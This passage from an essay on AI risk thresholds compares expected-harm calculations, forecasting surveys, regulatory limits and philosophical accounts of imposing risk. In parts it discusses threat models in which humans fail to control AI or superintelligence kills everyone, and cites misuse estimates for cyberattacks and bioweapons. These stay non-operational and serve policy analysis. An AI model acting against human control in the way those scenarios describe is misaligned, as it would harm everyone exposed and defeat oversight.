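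The gap is likely to be widest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A firm with $20 billion in assets could cover at most a fifth of the $100 billion of harm in the example. For smaller accidents the gap may close or even reverse, because a scandal can cost the company more than the damage from the accident. Governments could narrow the gap by making developers pay in full for the harm they cause and requiring them to insure against it, though probably no insurer could cover an engineered pandemic.

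Other dangerous industries mostly separate setting the risk limit from showing that it is met. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan looked at nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing a technology's advantages against its harms, while companies have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. As in the Norwegian arrangement, the operator has to show that its plant is safe, which is sensible because it knows the plant best, but here it does not choose the limit.

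Campos and colleagues want the same for AI, with regulators setting the tolerance "through democratically legitimate processes". Until then, they want developers to publish their own tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. A regulator that sets the tolerance will count everyone's losses, which the company had no reason to do. But it will still have to choose a value for a life and decide how many times larger than the gain a cost must be to count as "grossly disproportionate", and expected utility theory doesn't determine either number.

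## Why the same calculation can give very different limits

The calculation for the invented release had a definite answer because every number was given. For a real model, competent analysts can disagree about the chance of a disaster by a factor of a hundred or more, and the limit depends on which number they choose. Even analysts who agree on every probability can reach different limits if they count different people or give extra weight to large disasters.

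### How likely a catastrophe is

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the risk of human extinction (Karger, Rosenberg et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). Specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, spent months making estimates and trying to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a population of 8 billion, that is 240 million or about 30 million expected deaths, so a safeguard could be worth about eight times more to the specialists than to the superforecasters.

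Nobody has a track record at predicting extinction, so it is hard to say whether to trust the specialists or the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. The median specialist expected an AI system to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but it happened in 2025. The specialists were closer, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction.

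The wording of the question also affects the estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question covered only cases where humans fail to control AI, the median was 10%, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. The average answer to the broader question was also about three times the median, because some researchers gave very high numbers. An analyst who uses the average will therefore calculate about three times as much expected harm as one who uses the median. Individual estimates can be higher still. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, earlier gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance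 of destroying us*.

Estimates can vary even for a narrower danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

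The experts then made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with language models as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would succeed at all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what current models add.

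Before seeing the results, these 77 people also estimated the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Suppose such an outbreak kills 100,000 people and a life is worth $10 million. The expected harm is then $50 million a year at the low end of that range and $10 billion at the high end, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth between $25 million and $5 billion a year. After the trial, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably.

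### What models of misuse have estimated

Risk models are meant to improve on a single guess by estimating its parts separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change as AI improved on two standard tests of hacking ability. A language model playing the part of five different experts also estimated these changes.

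The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the attackers, the attempts and the damage are each 70% lower, the total risk is 37 times lower. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger. A few very bad possibilities also pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of the estimates. Someone who discards those possibilities as outliers will get a much looser limit.

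The uncertainty grew as the assumed AI became more capable, so the estimates were least certain for the models that most need a limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a system as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. That estimate is proportional to the worldwide total of cyber harm without AI, which the paper puts at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying the total across that interval changes the estimate from about $14 billion to about $136 billion.

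The estimate also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders at all. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing and off-the-shelf malware, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The limit depends directly on these inputs. To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. That share rises to about 7% with the low figure for worldwide harm and falls to 0.7% with the high figure. The $1 billion comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, so using it for a yearly total is a further choice. Several of the inputs, including how much each form of restricted access helps, are the team's own assumptions.

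For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. They also found that the usual method of multiplying one probability per step understates the risk if an attacker can complete a step in several ways, for instance by making a pathogen or by getting it from a sample. In the earlier illustration, five steps with a 1-in-4 chance each gave 1 in 1,024 for the whole attack. If two of those steps can each be done by either of two independent routes, each with a 1-in-4 chance, the estimate roughly triples to about 1 in 334, even though no route has become easier.

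Expected harm depends on how many people an epidemic would kill as well as how likely it is. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, considers what would happen if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. If a study of realistic attack planning also gave worrying results, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, according to the paper. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. These figures imply an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic. With 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum in the forecasting surveys, the same increase in probability would mean only 500 expected deaths a year. All the forecasts were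 highly uncertain.

### How much extinction risk growth can justify

The calculation can give different limits even when everyone agrees on the facts. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long we should keep using AI if it makes people 10% richer every year but carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. The answer depends very strongly on how much people who are already rich benefit from extra income.

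In Jones's simplest model, another year of AI permanently raises income by 10% but brings a 1% chance of losing everything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. The gain from continuing is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.01 × v, so people should continue as long as v is below 10. Jones starts from a v of about 6, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. As people get richer, v rises, because life becomes more pleasant while each extra dollar matters less. They should stop when v reaches 10.

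Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case v rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to get from 6 to 10. By then income is 55 times higher, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

With stronger curvature, each doubling of income might add only half as much wellbeing as the one before. Then v reaches 10 after about four and a half years, when income is 57% higher, and the accepted chance of extinction is only about 4%. Wellbeing also has a ceiling in this case, which on Jones's starting figures is one-sixth above the present level, so even infinite income would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

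One curve gives an acceptable extinction risk eight times as high as the other, and it would be hard to find out which is right by observing people whose incomes have never risen 55-fold. The yearly risk matters at least as much as the choice of curve. If it is 2% instead of 1%, people should continue only while v is below 5. Since v is already 6, they should never start, whichever curve is correct.

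Jones also considers the possibility that AI helps people live longer. This raises the acceptable risk a great deal, even under strong curvature, because an extra decade of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra million dollars does.

### Which people count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could end most ageing and disease if it goes well. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, because everyone now alive will die without it.

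His simplest calculation runs roughly as follows. People have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Taking the gamble increases a person's expected lifespan if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97%.

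Waiting to build advanced AI may make it safer, so it doesn't follow that we should build it tomorrow. But about 60 million people, or 0.75% of everyone alive, die each year, and they would miss the benefits. If the risk is 20% today, these figures imply that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's more detailed models include discounting and differences in the quality of life. Under many of the settings, the best strategy in these models is to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

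All of this counts only people who exist now, a restriction Bostrom adopts deliberately and not as his final view of what we should do. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered a utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone who could ever live. That person would accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just one in a billion. The figure of 0.6 percentage points is about six million times larger, a far bigger gap than the one between any two groups of forecasters. The difference depends on whether people who don't exist yet have a claim on us.

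In Jones's simplest model, counting future people does not change the acceptable risk. Extinction would deprive all later generations of their lives, but they would all enjoy the higher income if humanity survived, so including a trillion future people scales the loss and the gain equally. This holds only if building AI now is the only way to get that income. If a later, safer version could provide the same growth, building it early would gain only a few decades of extra income while still risking the whole future. A planner who counts future people should then accept far less risk than Jones's model allows.

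How much worse extinction is than other disasters also depends on whether future people count. Breakthrough Journal, a publication sceptical of predictions of technological doom, criticises a 2025 RAND Corporation study for setting nuclear war aside as an extinction risk because there are too few warheads to kill everybody. If only people now alive count, a war that kills 4 billion is half as bad as extinction, and setting it aside would be strange. But survivors of such a war could rebuild, so for someone who counts all possible future people, the difference between 4 billion deaths and 8 billion may be most of what matters.

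### When the worst case takes over the sum

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, compared with ten from the attack in the hypothetical release. If an analyst includes that chance of extinction, it accounts for almost the entire total. If the chance is one in a billion, it adds only eight deaths. No test of a model can distinguish between these two probabilities, so the total depends mostly on the number we know least about.

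In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that in some conditions an expected-harm calculation has no finite answer. This result, known as the dismal theorem, requires a "fat tail", meaning that as outcomes get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset the greater harm. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when we have little data. We have to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and from a short record we can't rule out that they vary much more than we have seen.

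Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a disaster reduces incomes to a tenth of today's, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it reduces them to a hundredth, and so on, with each tenfold fall ten times less likely. Under the stronger of the two curves in Jones's model, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of today's income and 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.1, then 1, then 10, then 100, and so on, so the sum grows without limit. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up almost everything it has today to provide a little more in the worst future.

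Few economists accept that conclusion. William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must grow without limit as income approaches zero. Societies don't behave as if that were true, since they spend only modest sums looking for asteroids that could end civilisation. Robert Pindyck added, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), that there are several possible catastrophes, and we can't spend nearly all our income preventing each of them.

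Weitzman knew that capping how bad the worst outcome can be would make the sum finite, but he pointed out that the answer would then depend heavily on the cap. In the example, if an extra dollar can be worth at most 10,000 times its value today, the sum is about 1.2. If the cap is a million times, the sum is about 12. For AI, a count of deaths among people now alive has a natural cap of 8 billion. An analyst who includes future generations has to choose another cap.

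The theorem is a good reason to distrust a precise total that includes extinction, but a poor reason to ban a technology, since the same reasoning could apply to the dangers of going without it. Breakthrough Journal makes the related complaint that seemingly precise claims about AI catastrophe often rest on assumptions and mathematics nobody has examined closely. This complaint applies equally to a developer that sets the chance of extinction at exactly zero.

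### A thousand deaths at once

Plain expected harm, as in the FAA's limit for rocket launches, gives no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but many regulators do. The Dutch nuclear rules cap the probability of an accident with at least 10 immediate deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident with n times as many deaths, the cap is n² times lower. A linear rule, which keeps expected deaths constant, would lower it only by a factor of n.

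| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit per year | Linear limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch limit is 100 times stricter, as if each death counted 100 times as much as a death in an accident that kills ten.

Large accidents arguably deserve extra weight because they can overwhelm hospitals, empty towns and destroy trust in public institutions, and a death count does not include this damage. But an analyst could add the damage to the calculation directly, and it does not obviously grow with the square of the number of deaths. The argument against extra weight is that the money spent preventing one large accident could often save more people, whose families grieve just as much, from smaller ones.

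The rule was written for nuclear plants and gives bizarre limits when applied to the outcomes people fear from AI. For 8 billion deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of about 1 in 60 sextillion (6 followed by 22 zeros) a year. No developer could show that it met such a limit. Even the linear rule gives a limit of 1 in 80 trillion.

Regulators disagree even about the acceptable probability of an event that kills 1,000 people. In a survey of industries and countries cited by Koessler and colleagues, it ranges from 1 in a million a year, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Both regulators also set a higher level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, 1 in 10,000 for the British and 1 in a billion for the Swiss. A risk of 1 in 10 million would therefore be acceptable under the British limits and a hundred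 times too high under the Swiss ones. Differences between the activities may explain some of the 100,000-fold gap between the acceptable levels, but probably not all of it. An AI regulator that wanted to copy an existing limit could find a precedent for almost any value in that range.

### Low estimates and missing harms

Because there is so much room for honest disagreement, a developer can get the answer it wants without lying, by choosing a slightly optimistic number each time. In the five-step attack, lowering each probability from 1 in 4 to 1 in 5 reduces the total from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 3,125, and no outsider could show that any of the five estimates was wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest a separate assessor for each step, but this helps less if all five work for the company and know which answer it would prefer.

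A developer can also reinterpret its own limit after seeing what its model can do, as Anthropic did. One of its thresholds concerns models that significantly help expert-backed teams to make biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its Opus 4.7 and many other models already give "significant help" if the wording is taken at face value. Anthropic rejected that reading as too literal, judged that the model did not pass the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. The company was open about the problem, and it may well be right that the wording was poor.

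An expected-harm calculation counts any harm that isn't on its list as zero. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it didn't fit a framework now limited to the company's definition of "severe harm". OpenAI still dealt with persuasion through its usage policies, but without published thresholds. In May 2026 the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. There is little sign that changes in the risk itself explain its removal and return.

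Harms are more likely to be left out of the calculation when they are hard to measure or audit, when they fall below a severity threshold, or when managing them would put a company at a disadvantage. A manipulated election could meet most of these conditions. Harms are also left out because of careless planning. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

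Omissions can make a model look either safer or more dangerous. The $67.9 billion estimate, for instance, leaves out all the ways AI could help defenders. Adding more harms while still ignoring those benefits would produce a different bias.

### Using a calculation when the inputs are uncertain

Defenders of calculation can accept nearly all of this. They usually reply that an analyst should vary the inputs and see whether the decision changes. Anterola and colleagues do this for public access to a model like Mythos Preview. They find that the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year even when they use the lowest figure for worldwide cybercrime, and also when they assume that defensive AI stops every common attack. Their conclusion about access limited to vetted customers is much less secure, because it depends on safeguards that nobody has measured properly. An uncertain calculation can therefore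 support a fairly firm judgement about public access, and it also shows that measuring the safeguards would help most.

Murray and colleagues published numbers they don't yet trust, partly so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "severe" may not know that their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

Where the decision does change, the regulator can add a safety margin. In the earlier example with a limit of one in a million, the safeguards could let through 1 attempt in 10,000. If the chance that such an attempt ends in disaster could plausibly be ten times the best estimate, the regulator can allow only 1 in 100,000 through. This protects the public against a tenfold error, but it could also keep a useful model off the market needlessly. The right size for the margin depends on which of these mistakes is worse.

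Neither varying the assumptions nor adding a safety margin can settle disagreements about values. Varying the assumptions about future people changes the answer by a factor of millions but doesn't show which assumption is correct, and a margin wide enough to cover both ends of that range would forbid almost everything.

Public deliberation doesn't remove the uncertainty either. A panel that approves a release is judging that the chance of disaster is low enough, even if nobody mentions a number. Discussion alone may not make the estimates converge. The participants in the 2022 tournament argued for months, and their median estimates of extinction from AI were still a factor of eight apart. The people who forecast outbreaks did come closer to agreement, but they had seen the results of a laboratory trial as well as each other's estimates.

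## Whether those exposed to a risk are owed a say

An analyst calculating expected harm counts everyone a risk might harm but doesn't have to ask their permission. Whether this matters depends on what is wrong with putting other people at risk. If the only thing wrong with it is the harm that tends to follow, a regulator needs only a good estimate of that harm. But if people have a claim against being put at risk in the first place, a developer could wrong them even if the estimate were perfect.

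Philosophers have defended both positions and several in between. The differences are clearest when two policies have the same expected harm but distribute it differently.

### Ten expected deaths, distributed in two ways

Suppose a developer in a country of ten million people has an AI system that designs industrial chemicals. If the developer releases it to the public, a few users will make poisons with it, and everyone in the country will face a small risk. If the developer keeps the system in a single laboratory and sells only the chemicals, leaks will endanger the 1,000 people who live nearby and nobody else. Under either policy, the deaths would happen separately, not in one large disaster.

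| | Public release | Single laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Yearly risk of death for each | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly benefit to each of the 10 million | $50 | $50 |

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) defines utilitarians as people who always choose the action with the greatest expected sum of wellbeing. At $10 million a life, the ten expected deaths under each policy amount to $100 million of harm, against $500 million of good. A utilitarian would therefore prefer either policy to doing without the system and be indifferent between the two. If public release caused 11 expected deaths instead of ten, a utilitarian would have to prefer the laboratory, even though each of its neighbours would face about 9,000 times the risk that anyone would face under public release.

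A utilitarian can find some reasons to spare the neighbours. They would live in fear, and some would move away. An analyst who asked them to price the risk would also record more harm than one who valued every death at $10 million, because somebody who accepts $10 for a 1-in-a-million chance of death would probably want much more than $100,000 for a 1-in-100 chance. But if nobody told the neighbours about the leaks, there would be no fear to count, and most people would think that secrecy made the policy worse.

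The best argument for the utilitarian position is that ten families grieve under either policy. Anyone who prefers public release at 11 expected deaths accepts one more expected death for a more even spread of risk, and has to explain why that is worth it.

### A right not to be put at risk

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), held that people have rights that nobody may override just to increase the total good. He saw that risk poses a problem for this view. Killing someone violates their rights, but it is hard to say how small a risk of death must be for imposing it to violate no rights. If imposing any risk violates rights, nobody may drive a car or light a gas stove without the consent of everyone nearby. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines the attempts to avoid this conclusion.

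One way to keep a right against being put at risk is to allow exceptions to it. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) describes a man who will die without a drug that his neighbour owns. She is away, so he takes a little of it. He does nothing wrong, but he owes her compensation, which suggests that he infringed a right of hers and was justified in doing so. McCarthy thinks we have the same kind of right against being put at risk. On his view, the greater the expected harm of a risk, the more good it takes to justify imposing it. A drive in the country that gives a man by the roadside a one-in-a-million chance of death needs very little justification. Speeding needs more, such as an injured passenger who has to get to hospital. Normally no amount of good justifies exposing somebody to high levels of radiation, and only that person's consent makes it permissible.

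The laboratory case looks much more like the radiation case than the driving case. A gain of $50 each for other people can't justify a yearly 1-in-100 chance of death, so the developer would need the neighbours' consent, and it could ask for it because their 1,000 addresses are known. Public release puts a burden 10,000 times lighter on each person. McCarthy's theory also permits driving because it excuses people from seeking consent when that would be unduly onerous, as it would be with the ten million people affected by public release.

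However, McCarthy also thinks that small infringements add up. He imagines a man who can dump a chemical either in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, or in a river, giving a million people a 1-in-a-million chance each. He argues that if dumping it in the pond is wrong, so is dumping it in the river. That is hard to deny, since the expected number of deaths is one for the river and a hundred-thousandth for the pond. But if rights add up in this way, ten million slight infringements might weigh as much as a thousand grave ones, and the theory comes close to comparing totals, as expected-harm calculation does. McCarthy concedes that nobody has a clear account of how rights aggregate. The alternative, a right against high risks only, avoids adding up small infringements, but it would let a developer expose all eight billion people to a risk just below the threshold without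 infringing anyone's rights.

McCarthy's account of compensation is more immediately useful. He argues that a guarantee to pay for any harm that results is worth as much to the person at risk as a payment in advance, and that it can be given without knowing the probability of harm. This would be very helpful for AI, where competent estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. But the guarantee is worth little to someone who dies, and the company can't fully honour it if the damage exceeds what it owns. It therefore works best for the moderate harms that worry people least. Holm concludes that compensation and thresholds both face serious practical problems, and that a right against risk probably can't be defended without an account of how much risk is too much. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only sketches.

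### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk, but in 2003 he proposed a different exception. He allows the exposure if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Driving usually qualifies, because you and I endanger each other but both get to work. On his view, a benefit to other people can't make up for a loss to me, so his test doesn't add up benefits and harms across people.

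Public release passes too, because everyone bears a risk priced at $10 and gets $50 in return. The laboratory fails, because a neighbour gets the same $50 for a risk priced at $100,000. But it could pass if the other beneficiaries paid the neighbours. Giving each neighbour $100,000 a year would cost $100 million, or about $10 for each person in the country, and everyone would still come out ahead. The country could still afford it if the neighbours wanted $400,000 each. For Hansson, these payments could make an unacceptable policy acceptable, but a utilitarian has no particular reason to insist on them, since they move money without preventing a death.

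It is less clear who decides what counts as an advantage. A person who dislikes AI may not think the system is worth $50 to her. If an analyst decides on her behalf, Hansson's test becomes a cost-benefit analysis carried out one person at a time, and it depends on the same uncertain probabilities. If she decides for herself, every person has a veto. The word "system" is also ambiguous. A developer could claim that AI as a whole will make everyone richer and healthier, and that this justifies the risk of any particular release.

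Someone in a country where a model is not on sale could die in an epidemic that the model helped to cause, and may get few of its benefits. Hansson's condition would at least require the developer to bring the benefits to such people or reduce the risk to them. Future people are a harder case because, although they may gain from a technology, they can't endanger us in return, so there is no real exchange with them.

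### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualists ask whether a policy can be justified to every individual. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and different people's objections can't be added together. Rüger illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian thinks enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life, but a contractualist thinks no number would, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

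Risk complicates this because a person's complaint looks very different before and after the event. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) uses a vaccine case that Rüger sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full health and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death.

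Ex post contractualists look at the losses people end up with. If the government chooses the risky vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. They therefore conclude that the government should choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg.

Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, judge a choice by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger scores full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The safe vaccine is worth 8 to any one child and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A parent who cared only about that child would choose the risky vaccine, and since every child is in the same position, the government can tell each of them that it did what was best for them. It could not say this about a third vaccine that cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 whom the doctors can already name. The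 expected deaths are the same as with the risky vaccine, but Frick would reject it in favour of the safe one.

In the chemical case, Frick's approach gives the answer that most people probably want. Public release improves everyone's prospects, so nobody has a complaint against it, while each neighbour of the laboratory has a very strong complaint against the other policy. The ex post approach has the much stranger result of forbidding both policies, because under either one there is less than a 1-in-20,000 chance that nobody dies in a given year, and the victim's complaint is far stronger than anyone's claim to $50. It would apparently also forbid driving and air travel, since those are certain to kill somebody too. Scanlon originally took the ex post approach, but Rüger reports that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

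Rüger thinks the change was a mistake, because ex ante judgements depend too much on what we happen to know. In his example, a villain will shoot either at a hostage in a weak glass box, who will die, or at 25 hostages in strong boxes, whose injuries will lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each of the 26 hostages has an equal chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's approach you should therefore let the person in the weak box die, and Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make that difference.

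The same thing happens with the laboratory if the developer draws its site by lot from 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each. Before the draw, each person has a 1-in-10,000 chance of living in the chosen town and, if they do, a 1-in-100 chance of dying. Their overall risk is 1 in a million, the same as with public release. Frick's approach would therefore permit the laboratory before the draw and condemn it afterwards. Some people would defend the lottery as fair, but a developer could also get the benefit of ignorance by never finding out who is most vulnerable to its model. Frick would accept ignorance only where finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect anyone to spend, so an AI regulator who used his test would have to make developers investigate who would be harmed. Real risks also rarely fall evenly. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that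 routine risky activities can't be broken down into identical individual gambles, which is how Frick treats the vaccines.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, and that the rest would rule out practically everything people do, because almost all conduct carries some risk to others. The chemical case supports her, because when everyone faces the same gamble, asking whether each person gains gives the same answer as adding up the gains.

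Appeals to hypothetical consent can end the same way. If people choose a policy before they know where they live, they face a 1-in-a-million risk either way and should be as indifferent as a utilitarian. If they know their addresses, the neighbours refuse. The result depends on how much we assume these hypothetical people know, and neither version consults real people.

### Giving reasons to actual people

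A philosopher could apply all of these tests without consulting anyone. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson think people are owed more. On their account of deliberative democracy, citizens and officials must justify binding decisions to each other with reasons that the people bound by them can understand and accept as fair, and must stay open to changing those decisions later. Maria Paola Ferretti treats technological risk as a burden of social cooperation, much like taxes, and holds that public institutions must distribute it on terms they can defend.

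One argument for this position is that moral theories disagree and nobody has shown which is right. Van de Poel (2025) describes pandemic decisions as involving moral as well as factual uncertainty, because governments had to decide how to weigh the greatest good against individual rights. An analyst who adds up expected harms has already taken a side in that disagreement. *Risk Ethics* cites Kristin Shrader-Frechette among the critics who object that measuring every harm in one unit depends on controversial values. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Shrader-Frechette also argued that when the science is uncertain, the benefit of the doubt should go to the people who would suffer the harm rather than to the producer.

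People who aren't experts also have reason to worry that the experts may be wrong, a possibility that experts tend to leave out. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, suggests that for an outsider this can be the largest part of the risk. A resident who is told that a leak has a 1-in-a-million chance, but who thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the engineers have badly misunderstood their plant, is not irrational to ignore the 1-in-a-million figure.

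But a duty to give reasons is weaker than a duty to hand over the decision. A regulator could give the public reasons by publishing its calculation, holding hearings, answering objections and revising its figures. This seems to me a gap in the argument for letting a citizen panel choose the limit.

Owing people reasons for a risk comes closer to owing them a say in it if the reasons have to satisfy those who reject the regulator's values, because the regulator can't find out whether the reasons satisfy them without asking.

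Even a real vote doesn't give the consent that a rights theorist wants. If the ten million people voted on the laboratory, the neighbours would make up 0.01% of the electorate, and everyone else would gain $50 by outvoting them. A veto would protect the neighbours, but if each of the 1,000 had one, a single resident could block $500 million of benefits or demand a fortune for agreeing. Democracies usually settle for less than consent. People accept laws they voted against because they had a fair chance to influence them and may win next time.

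That defence doesn't extend to people who had no vote. Only about one in 25 people lives in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, and an engineered epidemic wouldn't stop at the border. Future people can't take part at all, and although somebody can speak for them, they can't correct a representative who gets their interests wrong. A calculation of expected harm can at least count foreigners and future people equally, if the analyst chooses to.

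### The AI Act and the experts

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, apply the argument for participation to European law. They object that the Commission's draft treated an AI system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and left most judgements of acceptability to developers. For many high-risk systems, the developer could even choose whether to involve an outside auditor. Laux and colleagues call this paternalistic. Political theory offers reasons why experts' greater knowledge of the technology shouldn't give them more political power over which risks are acceptable. One of the paper's suggestions, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, is to put laypeople on the boards that assess risk.

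The criticism also applies to the final Act, which still leaves the first judgement to the provider. Laux and colleagues limit the criticism to AI in public services, where people often can't refuse to deal with the system and must fund it through their taxes. People can't opt out of an AI-assisted epidemic either, so the criticism arguably applies more strongly to frontier models.

The review's evidence about trust is thinner. Of its 71 papers, 33 were empirical, and none of those had participants from the EU or tested the effect of informed consent. According to one study, public engagement could reduce trust if it drew attention to too many hypothetical risks. Trust is also easy to manipulate, since people may feel reassured by a human supervisor who has almost no effect on the outcome. If people are owed a say, that remains true even when having one reduces their trust in the technology.

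### "Gambling with our lives"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported his claim that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He expected the pressure of the race to make it do so.

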